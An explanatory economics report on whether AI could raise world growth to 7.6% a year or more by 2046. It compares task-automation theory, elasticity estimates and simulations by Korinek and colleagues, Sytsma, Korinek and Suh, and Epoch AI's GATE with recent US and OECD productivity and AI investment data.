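For other elasticities, the exponent is 1 / (1 − *σ*) if workers move freely and *σ* / (1 − *σ*) if they stay where they are. The table shows the share of the world's tasks that AI would have to take over by 2046, beyond the automation already in the baseline.

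| Average growth over twenty years | Workers move freely, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move freely, elasticity 0.3 | Displaced workers find no other work, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 34% | 44% | 57% |
| 15% | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| 30% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

These assumptions are very unrealistic, and most of them make fast growth look easier than it is. AI isn't free, because it needs chips and power. If it cut the cost of a third of tasks by 90% instead of 100%, output would rise 1.7-fold, and growth would average 6.0%. Reaching 7.6% would then require automating half of all tasks. Displaced translators would need time to retrain as electricians, and many never would. The example also leaves out capital, so workers who change jobs need no extra tools or buildings. A third of the world's tasks includes a great deal of farming, building and cooking in poor countries, which software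 alone can't do.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. It leaves out faster research and any improvement in the machines that people already use.

Jones and Tonetti's own examples give smaller gains because they keep workers in their old tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all the mental work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 18% at their preferred value of 0.3.

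Long-run growth depends mostly on whether any essential task will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as caring for a dementia patient through a bad night, rewiring an old building, and playing professional sport. If 5% of tasks always need people, output rises a lot, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, perhaps 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years.

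Research also has weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti infer their value of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of that research puts the elasticity at about 0.3, and newer studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond by giving machines new tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one; an elasticity above one would remove the limit.

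Economists have measured these elasticities from small changes in wages and prices. Nobody knows whether they would hold if some tasks became a thousand times cheaper. People might reorganise production to avoid the scarce tasks, as shops did when they replaced counter staff with open shelves.

Jones and Tonetti also use the past to argue that weak links matter. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, US TFP growth since then would have been 87% lower, even with existing machines still improving. The result depends on how fast automation happened, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT when machines took over each of a long list of tasks. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

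Bottlenecks slow growth less if machines take over tasks quickly. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks doubles output. That adds 3.6 percentage points a year to growth if it takes twenty years, but almost 20 if it takes four. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a model in which growth may pass 20% a year by the time AI has automated 30% of tasks. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of his analysis sensible but expects automation sooner and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

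### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed testing theories of an approaching growth explosion against data from the national accounts. If information technology can easily replace other inputs, people and firms should spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Productivity growth should accelerate, capital should grow faster relative to output, and owners of capital should receive a larger share of national income.

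Most of the tests came out negative. The main exceptions were capital's share of income and the share of information equipment in the capital stock, both of which had been rising slowly. Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near.

Jones and Tonetti provide a partial update for the United States. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it, as an elasticity below one would imply. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, but an industry growing that fast adds only about 0.4 percentage points to overall economic growth if it makes up 3% of output.

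The capital share gives more support to the other side. It was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 but reached 42% by 2023. If it kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would pass two thirds in the 2080s. In the simple feedback formula, that is the point at which AI research could make growth explode.

Nordhaus's data describe computers that helped people work. An AI that can do a whole job might have a much higher elasticity than those computers did. His tests would also turn positive only after the economy had started to change, so they can't rule out a growth explosion later in the century. They are more informative about the next twenty years. For growth to reach 30% early enough to raise the average much over the period to 2046, spending on AI and the capital share would have to rise much faster within a few years.

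### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments over whether AI could speed up world growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their reasoning, argues that population growth limits how fast the economy expands, because companies can build more factories but can't produce more workers. AI workers would remove that limit, because companies could add them by spending more.

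Doubling the number of workers and the amount of capital would double output even if technology stood still. But a larger economy also does more research. If doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by 26%, as in the earlier example, doubling workers, capital and research effort together raises output about 2.5-fold. An economy with such increasing returns accelerates when it can reinvest its output in all its inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that a rapid switch to automation would itself bring a burst of extra output.

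In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against the claim that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

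The strength of their case is that growth accelerates even in standard models once machines can do what workers do. Its weakness is that it depends on AI replacing nearly all labour. If AI replaced only two thirds of it, growth would be very different, and the argument from increasing returns would not fully apply.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

The economists Moll and Imas accept all of this as theory in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet $40,000 that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*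 (2026).

They recommend asking how well off people will be in fifteen years before guessing a growth rate. Doubling output in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while 16.6% would make it ten times as large. This is a useful check, but intuition about the level of output can also mislead. Few people in 1820 would have believed that world output would rise almost a hundredfold by 2019, although that rise took two centuries.

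Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions, all of which must hold.

The sceptics' strongest point is that fast growth requires AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and software and call centres are a small part of what people do. Believers in fast growth answer that AI doesn't have to automate the whole economy. In the example with free automation, 15% growth for twenty years requires automating two thirds of tasks. Those tasks would still include a great deal of physical work, so this answer depends on robots improving soon after software does.

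People also have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects them to spend more on goods and services they value because a person provided them, which he calls the relational sector. He compares the change to the movement of 40% of the American workforce off farms. If most spending went to teachers, carers and performers, the result would be an extreme case of Baumol's growth disease.

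But such a sector could be small and still allow very fast growth. If people kept only a tenth of all tasks, the formula with free movement of labour would allow output to rise 100-fold, equivalent to about 26% growth a year for twenty years. By then everyone would work in the human sector, and further growth would depend on its productivity.

For AI to raise growth, somebody has to buy the output and firms have to invest to produce it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas traces the worry about too little demand to writers such as Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford, who argued that workers replaced by machines can't afford what the machines make. The usual answer is that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who can spend or invest it. Owners also tend to save more than workers, and in the AK model more saving means faster growth, as long as firms turn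 it into new machines. If firms expect too few customers, they won't invest, and the economy could fall into recession with its factories idle. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of feedback out of their scenarios.

AI must also not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. A single attack would lower the level of output, but growth could resume afterwards. To cut annual growth from 15% to 5%, attacks would have to destroy a further 9% or so of output every year.

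Moll and Imas's last condition, explosive technological progress from automated research, is more than the theory requires. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to make more machines would raise growth greatly without any research by AI. At the world's present investment rate, growth would reach 10% once a machine that could fully replace an average worker cost about four months of that worker's output. Research by AI might be the quickest way to get such a machine, but the economy would not need endless acceleration afterwards.

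The five conditions are also related, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would exaggerate the obstacles. AI good enough to automate most of the economy would probably also be good at research and at finding software flaws before attackers did. Even so, a long delay in automating physical work would by itself keep growth in single digits.

Moll and Imas's range applies only to advanced economies. If those economies grew by 4.5% a year instead of 1.9%, and growth elsewhere did not change, world growth on PPP weights would rise from 3.2% to about 4.2%. If growth in poorer countries also rose by 2.6 percentage points, world growth would reach 5.8%.

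## Simulations of AI-driven growth

Simulations turn assumptions about AI into year-by-year paths for output. In four recent models, the main results range from about 2% to 18% growth a year. The modellers disagree mostly about how much human work AI will replace and what share of output society will invest in building more AI.

### Anthropic's scenarios for the United States

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios cover the United States up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published them in September 2026. The institute is part of Anthropic, which develops Claude and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. An interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own assumptions. Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

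In the model, output comes from many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. The first five rows of the table show the inputs that define each scenario.

| United States | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
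| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use it for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
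| GDP growth over the last twelve months | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does. That share was 1.4% in mid-2026 and reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030. The 2026 figures come from data on how people use Claude and from a Census Bureau survey of firms, while the 2030 figures are assumptions.

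In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also build up capital to run the AI. The capital stock ends 56% larger than it would otherwise have been. The usual ratio of 1.5 between output gains and TFP gains would turn the 13.4% TFP gain into a GDP gain of about 21%, but it does not allow for automation, which moves work from people to machines and so needs extra investment. If every country gained as much as the United States does in this scenario, world growth would average about 8% over the six years to 2030, compared with 6.4% under the usual ratio.

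The 15.4% is a peak rate. US growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10% a year from mid-2026 and 6.9% from 2024, the model's starting date. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

### Scarce capital and slow research

AI's effect on output depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in capital's rental price increases its supply by 3%, then rerun the extreme scenario with other values for this response.

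| Extra capital when its rental price rises by 1% | US GDP above the no-AI path | Average wage relative to the no-AI path | Yearly return on capital after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| 3% (main case) | 32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| 6% | 37% | +18% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited, at the present price | 43% | +30% | 6.5% |

When capital is scarce, firms bid up the price of chips and data centres. Owners of capital then take much of the gain that would otherwise have raised wages, and firms automate with less equipment than they would like. Even in the main case, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labour receives a 25% smaller share of an economy that is 32% larger.

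Extra research adds little to growth in any scenario. In the model, research spending rises from 3.5% of GDP in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030 with or without AI, so AI increases the research budget only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5% higher, the budget is 5% higher, and TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. In the extreme scenario, the budget ends up about 32% larger. That increase would raise the stock of ideas by 10% if sustained for decades, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger.

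The modellers choose how many tasks AI can affect and how productive it is, and nothing in the simulation changes those numbers. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, they have to include that effect in the numbers they choose. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model estimates what such AI would do to the economy by 2030, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone will build it.

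Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule any of them out. Some of their reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

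The model's largest omission is robots, which is the main reason the simulations stop at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes, policy responses and the effect of the data-centre boom on demand. The extreme scenario could be worse than it looks, because 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in it and the model doesn't count the spending they would cut, which could cause a recession.

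### What American adults expect

To see which scenario the public's views resemble, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. The survey did not include a question about economic growth.

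The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 but thought people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. When the economists ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was US GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3% a year, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19% above the no-AI path for GDP and from 3% to 10% a year for growth. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions.

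The figures depend heavily on the first question. The economists converted six tasks out of eight into 71% of all knowledge work. But when people in cognitive jobs were asked about their own work, the median respondent said AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their hours. Using 27% instead would mean that AI can affect about 17% of tasks in the economy, below even the modest scenario. The answers may differ because people know their own jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping, or because they find it hard to imagine a machine replacing them.

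### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, simulates a longer period, from 2025 to 2045. The model uses US data but is meant to represent advanced economies in general. It compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive but never works independently. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in both production and research:

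output = capital^0.35 × [technology × (human workers + *ω* × AI agents)]^0.65

number of AI agents = *χ* × stock of computing hardware

Here *ω* is the amount of work one agent does compared with one person, between 1 and 10, and *χ* is the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run. Part of each year's output buys hardware, which runs more agents, which produce more output. Hardware also gets 15% cheaper every year. From a date between 2026 and 2030, *χ* rises as prices fall, which represents agents copying and improving themselves.

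Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs afresh from wide ranges each time.

| Advanced economy, 2025–45 | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agents therefore add 3.8 percentage points a year to growth on average and 2.6 points at the median. In the results table, the Agent World economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of the Tool World economy, though Sytsma describes it as three times the size in some passages and nearly four times in another.

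Even that figure describes few of the runs well. In a typical run, growth of 4.6% a year instead of 2.0% makes Agent World's economy about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after twenty years, rather than three and a half times. The mean is much higher because the feedback between output and agents makes the economy enormous when the draws are favourable, while unfavourable draws can't push growth far below Tool World's. Agent World grew more slowly in only 2% of runs, and then by just 0.1 percentage points a year on average. In the most favourable runs its GDP was several orders of magnitude larger, and a single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to the average of 1,000 runs.

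Three inputs explain most of the variation between runs: how many agents a unit of hardware can run, what share of GDP society spends on computing hardware (0.3% to 10%), and how productive agents are as researchers. Sytsma grades the evidence for every input. The first and third are "highly speculative", and the second has limited evidence. The well-measured inputs, such as the capital share and population growth, hardly affect the gap between the two worlds.

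The range for the most important input looks pessimistic by Sytsma's own arithmetic. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a brain-like agent working a person's average hours needs around 2 × 10^19 operations a day. At the most favourable value in the range, an agent uses more than 400 times as many, and at the least favourable, more than 400,000 times as many. More efficient agents could therefore produce faster growth than any of these runs show.

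Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. In the simulation, agents are perfect substitutes for people in all work, including physical work. Displaced workers cause no disruption, energy never runs short, and developers know how to keep agents safe. For these reasons, Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound on the economic benefits, but the hardware arithmetic suggests that the benefits could be larger.

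In most fast runs, the acceleration comes after 2040. Economies where agents make up at least 90% of researchers by then grow much faster than Tool World. Different passages put the gap in annual growth in 2045 at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. Economies where agents make up less than half of researchers gain little, so Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a small part of the benefit. But the runs with the most AI researchers also have the most AI workers of every kind, so they do not show that handing research to AI would have the same effect in an economy with few agents.

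Sytsma also estimates that, through 2045, the safety benefit of keeping AI as a tool would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 GDP to justify the restriction, depending on society's attitude to risk. That threshold is low if agents carry a serious risk of catastrophe, although a longer horizon would raise it.

### Korinek and Suh's path to 18% growth

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. They eventually do all human work if its complexity has a limit, which Korinek and Suh think plausible because the brain's computing power is finite; otherwise, some work always remains for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, calls this spread of task complexity the key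 difference between its four scenarios.

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the long-run growth rate is

0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 2%

which is close to the record of the advanced economies. Two other scenarios end in full automation, after 20 years in the baseline case and after 5 in the aggressive one. Korinek and Suh took those dates from the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes labour abundant, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. After about nine years labour is scarce again, and further growth depends on slow progress with those tasks.

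Once machines can do everything, the economy follows the AK model, and in the long run it grows by

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) / risk aversion = (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount future wellbeing. Risk aversion of 2 means people are fairly reluctant to accept low consumption now for higher consumption later. The growth figure excludes any speedup in research. An extension of the model that includes automated research can produce even faster growth.

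The formula hides a very large change in behaviour. For capital to grow by 18% a year while 10% of it wears out, the economy has to invest (0.18 + 0.10) / 0.5, or 56% of its output, a larger share than China invested at its peak. Households in the model agree to this because the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% a year to 40%. If they kept investing 24.6% of output, as the world does now, growth would be only

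0.246 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 2.3%

even with every task automated. For 7.6% growth they would have to invest 35%.

A rich minority might well save this much, because the owners of capital receive almost all the income after full automation. But the model has one representative household that owns everything, so it can't show whether people without capital would vote to tax the owners or whether the owners would prefer to spend. The return on capital might also fall if machines ran short of a resource in fixed supply.

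Korinek and Suh test that last possibility by adding a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income. Growth eventually stops, instead of continuing at 18%, because the same minerals are spread over more machines. With the quantity of minerals set at one and the paper's other values unchanged, consumption would at first grow by about 12% a year after full automation, and output would rise several thousandfold before growth ended. A fixed factor with such a small share of income slows growth within twenty years but still leaves it very fast.

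### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, models the whole world economy. It derives the date of full automation from investment, whereas Korinek and Suh assume one. Users can adjust its settings in an online simulator, so it can produce many growth paths.

The model's three parts form a loop. First, investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. Together these determine effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency. Second, more effective compute lets developers train AI that can do more kinds of tasks and run more copies of it. Third, the AI's work raises output, which pays for more investment.

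The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the effective compute used in training. Suppose that full automation requires 100,000 times as much effective compute as the start of new automation. Each tenfold increase then automates a fifth of the work that remained at the start. Full automation takes five years if effective compute grows tenfold every year, and twenty years if it grows tenfold every four years. If a user sets a smaller gap between the start of new automation and full automation, the same rate of technical progress produces a sudden transition.

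In *GATE*, growth accelerates because companies can add labour by building AI. The model holds total factor productivity constant, and AI does not automate research. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the effects of other research on productivity, so its results could be too low in this respect.

Several features slow the transition. Companies that expand quickly pay more for each unit of capital, according to the formula

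total cost = *I* + *a* × *I*² / (2*K*)

where *I* is the amount of new capital, *K* is the existing stock and *a* measures how hard it is to expand quickly. If *a* were one year, adding 10% to the capital stock within a year would cost 5% more than the capital itself, and doubling the stock would cost 50% more. Users can also add physical limits on chips and software, energy constraints and a fixed factor such as land.

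The most generous assumption is that a single benevolent planner chooses all investment for the whole world and knows in advance how automation will unfold. Such a planner would start building data centres long before they paid off, and would fund research even when competitors could copy the results. Real companies can't be sure when their investments will pay off or whether competitors will take the profits from their research. Epoch AI warns that ignoring the problem of copying may create a "substantial upward bias" and provides an option that reduces spending on research.

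Another option makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall. This reduces early investment, but the stall never happens in the simulation, because AI always automates everything eventually if compute keeps growing. Users can set full automation far in the future, but the option can't simulate an economy in which people invest heavily and AI then reaches a permanent limit. *GATE* also treats manual and mental tasks alike, so it has no separate delay for robots.

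### The four models side by side

| Model | Economy and period | What AI can replace | Growth per year | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | United States, to 2030 | Up to 30% of all work by 2030, none of it physical | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the last year | Robots, feedback from AI research to better AI, recessions |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Advanced economies, 2025–45 | No workers | 2.0% on average | New tasks, partial automation |
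| Sytsma, Agent World | Advanced economies, 2025–45 | All workers, as hardware allows | 5.8% mean, 4.6% median | Disruption, energy limits, accidents |
| Korinek and Suh | An advanced economy, no fixed end date | Some or all workers, on an assumed schedule | 2% with business as usual, 18% in the long run after full automation | Unequal ownership of capital, delays in building it |
| *GATE* | World, period and settings chosen by the user | Eventually all workers | Depends on the settings | Automated research outside AI, robots as a separate hurdle, competing investors |

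### Which runs average 7.6% for twenty years

Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario easily passes the benchmark of 7.6% average annual growth. Even if growth stayed at 2% for the first five years and then rose to 18%, it would average 13.8% over the twenty years, and output would grow to 13 times its initial level. Their baseline scenario is less certain to pass because full automation takes all twenty years, though growth accelerates somewhat earlier, when machines have taken over so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce. If growth then jumped from 2% to 18%, it would have to do so by about the thirteenth year to meet the benchmark.

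In Sytsma's Agent World, agents add an average of 4.0 percentage points to the no-AI growth rate. If every country gained that much, world growth would rise from 3.2% to about 7.2%, which is below the 7.6% benchmark. With the median gain, it would rise to 6.0%. Tool World is far below the benchmark. Some Agent World runs, though fewer than half, do reach 7.6%, since growth there sometimes exceeds growth in Tool World by more than 10 percentage points a year. These runs combine agents that need little hardware with heavy spending on hardware.

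The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues end too early to cover the full twenty years, but their equations can give a rough idea of the later years. Suppose that by 2046 AI does all cognitive work in the United States and no physical work, that everyone it displaces has found another job, and that the other settings of the extreme scenario still hold. If AI is no more productive at each task than in 2030, US GDP is 2.35 times its no-AI level by 2046, and growth averages 6.5% a year. If the productivity gain keeps rising at the scenario's pace, AI is eleven times as productive as a person by 2046, GDP is four times its no-AI level, and growth averages 9.3% a year.

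This last result is the only one here that reaches 7.6% without robots, but it would require six in ten American workers to move into physical and personal work within twenty years. It also covers only the United States, where an unusually large share of people do office work.

*GATE* can produce world growth above the benchmark if the user sets the requirements for full automation low enough that it arrives early. The faster output can grow afterwards, the later automation can arrive. If the economy grows by 3.2% a year until AI replaces all labour and by 18% a year from then on, it needs a little over six years at the faster rate to average 7.6% over twenty years, so full automation would have to come by about 2040.

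### Results from inputs that nobody has observed

No economy has ever contained an AI that could do everything a worker does. Modellers can measure how people use today's AI and how much of their income they save, but they have to guess how many agents a data centre will run and whether households will save half their income when capital earns 40%. Because the simulations depend on these guesses, their results aren't forecasts, however precise the calculations.

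The share of runs with a given outcome isn't a probability either, because it depends on how the modeller samples the inputs. Sytsma's range for the number of agents per unit of hardware runs from 0.00001 to 0.01. Sampling evenly across that range puts 90% of the values above 0.001, while sampling evenly across powers of ten puts only a third there. Nobody has evidence that favours one method over the other, yet the choice could greatly change the mean and median growth rates.

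The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their theory. Anton Korinek co-wrote two of them, Sytsma drew on Korinek's work with Suh for the production function, and *GATE* uses similar ideas about automation and capital. If the shared theory is wrong about how easily machines can replace people, all four models will be wrong.

Simulations can show which beliefs are consistent with each other. Expecting AI to remain a tool is inconsistent with expecting it to bring growth of 7.6%, at least on Sytsma's assumptions. Anyone who expects 18% growth after full automation has to explain who will save more than half of the world's output.

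Simulations also show which measurements would be most useful. In Sytsma's model, the number of chips an agent needs to do a worker's job matters far more than the exact capital share, and people can start to measure it as companies deploy agents. For Korinek and colleagues, the useful numbers are the share of tasks AI can do, how often firms use it and how much it saves each time. Their extreme scenario requires AI's share of all American work to rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% by the start of 2030, doubling about every ten months.

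## What the data show so far

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. In most other rich countries, productivity growth has stayed close to its weak earlier trend. So far AI has raised GDP mainly through spending on chips and data centres. Its effect through what people produce with them is much less clear.

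### Productivity in the United States and other rich countries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour grew by 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since 2020. This is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Quarterly rates are erratic, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

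Productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.3% a year at American nonfarm businesses since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. If it had kept growing at the slower rate, it would now be about 5% lower. But the recent pace is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year.

The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) compares countries by GDP per hour worked across the whole economy. Its figures for 2025 are preliminary.

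| Growth of GDP per hour worked | 2010–19, per year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | under 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| European Union | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Japan | – | −1.3% | 1.3% |
| South Korea | – | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| All OECD countries | 1.3% | 1.2% | – |

The EU's growth averaged 0.8% over the two years, less than in the 2010s, although it looks stronger in 2025. In 2024, growth exceeded its 2010s average in only 11 OECD countries. China, India and most other emerging economies are not OECD members, so the table covers well under half of the world's workers.

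AI may explain part of the American improvement. In 2024, total factor productivity in OECD countries grew fastest in information and professional services, where firms use AI most. But the OECD lists other possible causes. The pandemic pushed firms to digitise, companies stopped keeping workers they did not need, and more services became tradable across borders.

To look for AI's effect, US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* reports that productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in construction or transport. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the exposed industries' lead probably has older causes.

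### Why investment raises GDP before productivity

GDP includes investment, so building a data centre adds to GDP before the centre opens. Any productivity gain comes later, when people use its computing power to produce something.

To calculate GDP from spending, statisticians add up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports because the spending figures include goods made abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Texas, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million. US GDP therefore rises by $40 million, the value of the work done in the United States.

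Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import, but it is also added as investment, or as inventories if it is still in a warehouse. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, according to analysts at the firm Euler. The newspaper concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back, but the 1.5 points include only the subtraction, so they don't establish this.

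Investment raises growth only while it is increasing. Raising data-centre spending from 1% of GDP to 2% raises the level of GDP once, but keeping it at 2% adds nothing further to growth unless the data centres make people more productive.

Productivity can appear to fall at first when firms adopt AI. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year. Its output drops by 5%, and the statistics show lower productivity because they do not count a better way of working as an investment. If output then rises to 10% above its original level, productivity appears to rise by 16%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Weak figures now are therefore equally consistent with large gains later and with no gains at all.

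### AI's contribution to growth in 2026

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that this spending, net of those imports, added 0.73 percentage points to annualised US growth of 2.1% in the first quarter. Subtracting the imports lowered the estimate by 0.45 points, from about 1.2.

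The economist Menzie Chinn gives slightly different figures from the same research in Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, with AI-related spending contributing 0.63 percentage points of 1.6% growth. Either way, it accounts for more than a third of growth in that quarter. This probably overstates AI's contribution, because the total includes a lot of software and power facilities that companies would have bought anyway.

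The Dutch bank ING also puts AI's contribution at about a third of US growth in 2026. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% that year, Hou reports, so a third would be nearly 0.8 percentage points. ING economist James Knightley estimates that technology investment accounted for half of growth in the year to the second quarter, before subtracting imports.

US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from GDP growth as investment in computers and software added. The quarter may be unusual, because importers were hurrying to beat a 15% tariff on some semiconductor materials that took effect on 4 December. The comparison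 also leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

Imports and exports cancel out in world GDP, so the imports subtracted in calculating US GDP are added as exports in Taiwan and South Korea. The IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026, helped by foreign demand for its chips.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The increase of $330 billion equals roughly 0.28% of world GDP, so it could account for almost 0.3 points of world growth at market exchange rates. However, some of the money buys land, which does not count towards GDP, and some goes on higher chip prices instead of more chips. Not all of it is for AI. Servers and networking equipment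 made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. The estimate also leaves out the many other companies building data centres.

The IMF describes AI as a boost to demand so far, and considers it an open question whether higher productivity will follow.

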